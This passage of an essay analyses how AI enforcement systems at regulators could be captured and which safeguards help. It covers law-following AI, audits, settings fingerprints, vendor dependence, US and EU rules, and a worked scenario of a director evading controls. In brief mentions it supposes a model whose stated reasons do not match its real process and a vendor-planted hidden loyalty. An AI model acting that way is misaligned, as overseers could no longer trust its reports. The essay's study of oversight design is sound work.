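A lack of staff has also held regulators back. Clive Rates, an accountant and Conservative candidate in Britain's May 2026 local elections, argues that AI removes this "last meaningful limit on bureaucratic power". Regulators with few staff had to concentrate on serious harm, but one with AI can scan every document and query every anomaly, like a speed camera that fines drivers for briefly touching 31 mph in a 30 mph zone. Its questions are easy to send but expensive to answer, especially for small businesses.

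Rates's argument about overreach also implies that automated enforcement can give firms more reason to seek capture. Suppose a breach carries a $200,000 fine and the regulator can pursue only one breach in 20, so a firm that commits the breach expects to lose $10,000. If software pursues every breach, the firm expects to lose $200,000, and an exemption is worth 20 times as much to it. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, automation has raised the firm's stake, so the system needs stronger protection against capture than the inspectors did.

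Rules that nobody fully obeys also give whoever controls enforcement a lawful reason to act against almost anyone. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that scholars at the Cambridge workshop raised a related concern. If European regulators monitored compliance with data protection law comprehensively instead of selectively, rules they now rarely enforce could have effects that legislators never intended.

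*Rates* overstates how far staff numbers have stopped limiting regulators. The SEC got better tools and still brought fewer cases, partly because it had lost the people who turn alerts into cases. Language models can now do some of that work, such as reading documents and drafting, so staff numbers will probably limit regulators less over time.

### The case for a tireless enforcer

Human discretion also protects the well connected. A large bank can send a former regulator to explain a breach informally, while a shopkeeper may get only a letter. Customs inspectors in Madagascar were more lenient with the most valuable shipments. An AI enforcement system that can run continuously could remove that advantage, but only if someone directs it at powerful people and companies.

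The IRS has concentrated on auditing poor people who claim tax credits partly because checking a credit claim costs it far less than auditing business income. If AI made complicated audits much cheaper, the agency would have less reason to focus on poor claimants, though it could still choose to.

Defenders of automation also point to the records it leaves, like those that exposed Madagascar's customs scheme. But these records protect the public only if people outside the agency can see them. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures where governments were more capable and more digitised, after allowing for the growth of AI. Agencies in those countries may have dealt with failures internally, out of sight of voters and journalists, but the result is weak evidence of concealment because such governments may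 simply make fewer mistakes.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law require high-stakes government AI agents to refuse illegal orders and illegal methods, and bar agents from certain roles unless they can be shown to do so. They argue against a ban on government AI agents because it would sacrifice better public services, and because officials may need trusted AI to oversee private AI they can't evaluate themselves. Earlier scholars imagined engineers translating a few rules into code, but current models can read statutes and court decisions directly.

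This proposal protects the decision and the override. A model asked to invent evidence against a firm, or to close a case for a bribe, should refuse. But much capture involves lawful instructions. An agency head who wants to protect a friend's firm could tell the model to pursue only cases with losses above $5 million, knowing the firm's victims lost less. Agencies have wide discretion over priorities, so the model would probably have no legal grounds to object.

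Someone must also decide what the law means. Participants at the Cambridge workshop discussed whether such a system should follow a statute's literal text or its purpose, and whether it should predict what a court would say. That choice could determine who controls the system. If a model had to follow the president's interpretations of the law, as independent regulators have had to since February 2025, a White House memo could change what it treated as unlawful.

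A controller could also replace the model, give it false facts or divide an illegal task into harmless-looking parts. Regulated firms could exploit the model's caution by sending it arguments that an investigation was illegal. If the model refused too readily, it would shield those firms from enforcement.

No agency has tested the proposal against a determined controller. The die-rolling experiment suggests that explicit bans help. Models have also become much better at legal reasoning. According to the workshop's report, OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams, while GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022. These grades show that a model can identify an illegal order, but it might still obey one.

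*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether law-following AI is technically feasible and whether AI can bear legal duties without being a legal person. Participants at the workshop disagreed about how much rigour to demand, since people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support. But few disputed that the threat of legal liability would deter government AI less than it deters government employees.

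### Tests for delegating decisions

Legislatures have long delegated power to agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their purpose, sometimes through capture. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on that experience to suggest when people should let AI help govern AI. The same tests suit an automated enforcer:

- The delegation should have a specific, limited purpose. In American law, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. An instruction to find "highest-value" tax cases would be too vague unless it defined value.
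- People should keep some decisions for themselves. Caputo's candidates include critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI. For an enforcer, they might include the objective and any exemption for a named firm.
- The system should give its real reasons and consider the whole record, so that a court can review the process even if it can't judge the technical answer.
- Affected people should be able to comment, and the system should address what they say.

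The first two tests protect the objective, and the third protects the decision. A controller could still define the purpose so broadly that it excludes nothing, and well-funded firms could dominate the comments. A model might also give reasons that have little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes researchers will learn to check a model's reasons more thoroughly than they can check a person's, but he calls his analysis preliminary.

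The main evidence for these tests is their long use with human agencies, where they have made decisions easier to review without eliminating capture. They can also be slow and laborious. According to Caputo's 2026 article, changing one number in the American standard for fine-particle pollution took three years and 700,000 public comments.

That article proposes rules for the software itself. An agency would keep a file on each AI system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an update changed the system so much that it effectively amended a rule, the agency would have to hold a new public process. This would cover a vendor's routine update that made a model more likely to break rules. But the agency would normally be the first to judge whether a change was large enough to require that process, and it could call a change maintenance when it was actually a favour.

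Caputo also wants courts to give more weight to decisions made with AI that an agency has audited against set standards. This would reward careful agencies, and one audit could cover thousands of cases. The proposal would also make the auditor a more valuable target for capture.

### Separate bodies and outside checks

Another proposal has one body set the objective, a second run the system and a third audit it. This can protect every control point inside the system, and dividing information among regulators can make capture harder in theory. The arrangement fails if one person can appoint and dismiss the heads of all three bodies, or if nobody guards a connection between them, as when customs staff in Madagascar switched off the message to the outside company that assigned inspectors.

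The auditor needs protection from the people it audits. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies. The Government Accountability Office is harder for a president to control because it works for Congress, but it can still do little if Congress supports the president or ignores its reports.

Publishing the objective and logging every change would protect the settings, but agencies have a reason to keep the details secret. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, accepts in *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the risk of gaming may justify disclosing less about enforcement systems. Karanicolas would withhold information only if disclosure would clearly harm enforcement and that harm would outweigh the public's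 interest in knowing.

A regulator can keep its settings secret and still let an auditor check them by publishing its objective along with a cryptographic fingerprint of the settings. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the settings file, and changing even one threshold produces a different code. Outsiders couldn't read the settings, but an auditor could later confirm that the regulator had used the version it registered. Whoever controls the system could still defeat this safeguard by changing the data instead of the settings.

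Random human re-examination protects the data, detection and case selection. Reviewers would judge a sample of cases, including some the software had passed as harmless. They would not see the software's conclusions, which helps keep the review from becoming a formality. Niu gives a parallel from China's Tang dynasty, when the court eunuchs who carried reports to the emperor gained power by choosing which he saw first. The emperor still made the final decision, but he based it on the reports the eunuchs had shown him.

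Random samples can be useful, as when the IRS's random audits let researchers test a different objective. But in Madagascar, warning that cases would be reviewed later didn't raise tax collection, so re-examination seems better at revealing problems than at deterring them when nobody expects consequences. Whoever supplies the list of cases to sample from can also defeat the review by leaving some out.

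### Dependence on vendors

An agency that rents a model may not know how it works or when the vendor will change it. The vendor can also raise the price or withdraw the model, and may sell to the firms the agency regulates. If someone at the vendor had given the model a hidden loyalty, the agency might have no way to detect it.

Buying models from several vendors protects enforcement software against failure or favouritism by any one vendor, but only if the models behave differently and somebody investigates when they disagree. Claude blocked the inflated trades in the simulated coffee market, but models with similar training could all miss the same violation. Whoever controls the system could also defeat the arrangement by deciding which model's answer counts.

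A government could instead own a model and run it on its own computers. The agency could keep one version as long as it needed, and auditors could inspect it. But public ownership moves control from the vendor to the officials who run the model. Albania's AKSHI, the subject of the contract-rigging investigation, is a public agency. No case shows whether public ownership would reduce capture of an AI enforcer overall.

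### What courts can review

Courts provide a check on decisions and appeals, mostly for people the government acts against. A firm fined because of a faulty program can demand evidence and challenge the reasoning. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court moved some civil-penalty cases from agencies' own judges to federal courts and juries, which makes it harder for an agency to control both the accusation and the verdict.

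Courts offer much less help when an agency spares a firm than when it penalizes one. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should normally presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. It left open whether they could review a general policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning the agency's legal duties. A written exemption in software might be easier to challenge than an official's unexplained silence, but someone would first have to discover it and show that it had harmed them.

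### The rules on government AI

ACUS's *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) offers agencies a nonbinding framework for using these tools fairly, accurately and efficiently. It drew partly on White House guidance that called for public consultation, notice that an agency was using AI, and human reconsideration of adverse decisions. The Trump administration replaced that guidance four months after ACUS published its framework.

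The replacement, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), does bind agencies, including independent regulators such as the SEC. It is a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management. Its strictest requirements cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on rights or safety. According to Caputo, agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in the 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them, or 12%, as high-impact.

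Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, provide suitable human oversight and, when appropriate, let affected people appeal. It must stop using a system that doesn't comply.

These rules leave several openings for capture. The memorandum excludes software that follows only human-written rules, so a simple alert threshold might not count as AI. Its list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes identifying criminal suspects and enforcing trade sanctions, but not market surveillance. An agency could argue that an alert is not high-impact because it only starts an investigation. The memorandum does state that AI can create risks when it "silently declines to take an action",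 as software would if it overlooked a favoured firm.

The agency's chief AI officer, whom the agency head chooses, can also waive a requirement that would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Limited pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. These internal checks may catch careless staff or a poor vendor, but they offer little protection against the agency's head. OMB reviews from outside the agency but answers to the president. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so an investor who suspects favouritism can't sue to enforce it.

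OMB says agencies should consider contract terms that prevent dependence on one vendor, and should keep sufficient rights to their data. An agency that can't see a model's code or data may test the model by asking it questions, or by sending test cases to the vendor and receiving the results. The second method lets the vendor see the test cases.

A later memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies' contracts for language models to mandate compliance with "unbiased AI principles" (Edwards, 2026, *OMB Memo Outlines Contractual Requirements to Ensure Compliance With Unbiased AI Principles*). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it (Digital Policy Alert, *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence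 through unbiased AI principles*). The contract terms could keep a vendor from favouring a political side, but they also give the officials who interpret "unbiased" some influence over how vendors design their models.

Federal records law helps preserve evidence. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) explained how agencies should decide which AI inputs, outputs and audit trails are federal records. Agencies may destroy those records only under an approved schedule. An official who deleted them to hide a favour would therefore break the law, but the guidance doesn't require anyone to examine them.

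The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. The high-risk list covers certain uses in policing, migration, courts and welfare, but not the ordinary supervision of banks or markets. The Act's preamble says that systems for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses.

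EU data protection law gives individuals some protection against significant decisions made entirely by software. It gives no such protection to companies or to members of the public harmed by leniency towards someone else. Like the American rules, it mainly protects people from wrongful government action, so it does little to expose favouritism.

### One favoured firm

Suppose the director of a market regulator wants to protect Northgate, a trading firm that places large orders and cancels them to move prices. The regulator's software sends an alert when a trading pattern scores above 90, and Northgate triggered 40 alerts last year. The regulator has adopted most of the safeguards above, and its auditor answers to parliament.

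The director first tells the AI model that drafts case files to close all 40 because Northgate's owner is a friend. The model refuses, and the log records his instruction.

He then raises the threshold to 95 for "liquidity providers", a group of six firms that includes Northgate, and says the change will reduce false alarms. Nothing in the request would cause the model to refuse it, and the log records his plausible explanation. An auditor with access only to the log would miss the effect of the change, but this auditor reruns last year's trades with the new threshold. Alerts for the group fall from 120 to 45, and Northgate's fall from 40 to 4, which is 36 of the 75 lost alerts. A third of earlier investigations into scores between 90 and 95 had led to charges, so many of the lost alerts were not false.

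Next the director persuades an exchange to label Northgate's cancelled orders as system tests, which the software ignores. The settings stay the same, so their fingerprint doesn't change either. Reviewers who draw their sample from the regulator's filtered database will never see the orders. If they draw it from brokers' original records, the chance of including at least one of 40 suspicious episodes is 87% with a 5% random sample and 33% with a 1% sample.

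The director's simplest option is to leave the software alone and let his staff close Northgate's files for lack of time. Investors probably can't challenge that in court. But if the regulator normally brings charges after 10% of alerts, the chance that none of Northgate's 40 alerts would lead to charges is about 1.5%. Northgate's cases might be unusually weak, so the auditor would have to read the files before accusing anyone.

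Under current American rules, the threshold might not count as AI, and the required reviewer would work for the director. Records law would require the agency to keep many of the files, and GAO could examine them if it knew where to look. OMB's memorandum would not require an outside body to rerun the trades.

The director's allies could also replace the auditor, or ask parliament to exempt liquidity providers by law. If parliament agreed, a law-following model would apply the exemption, and the logs would contain nothing improper. The auditor could still publish how many of the lost alerts belonged to Northgate, so voters would know who had gained from the new law.
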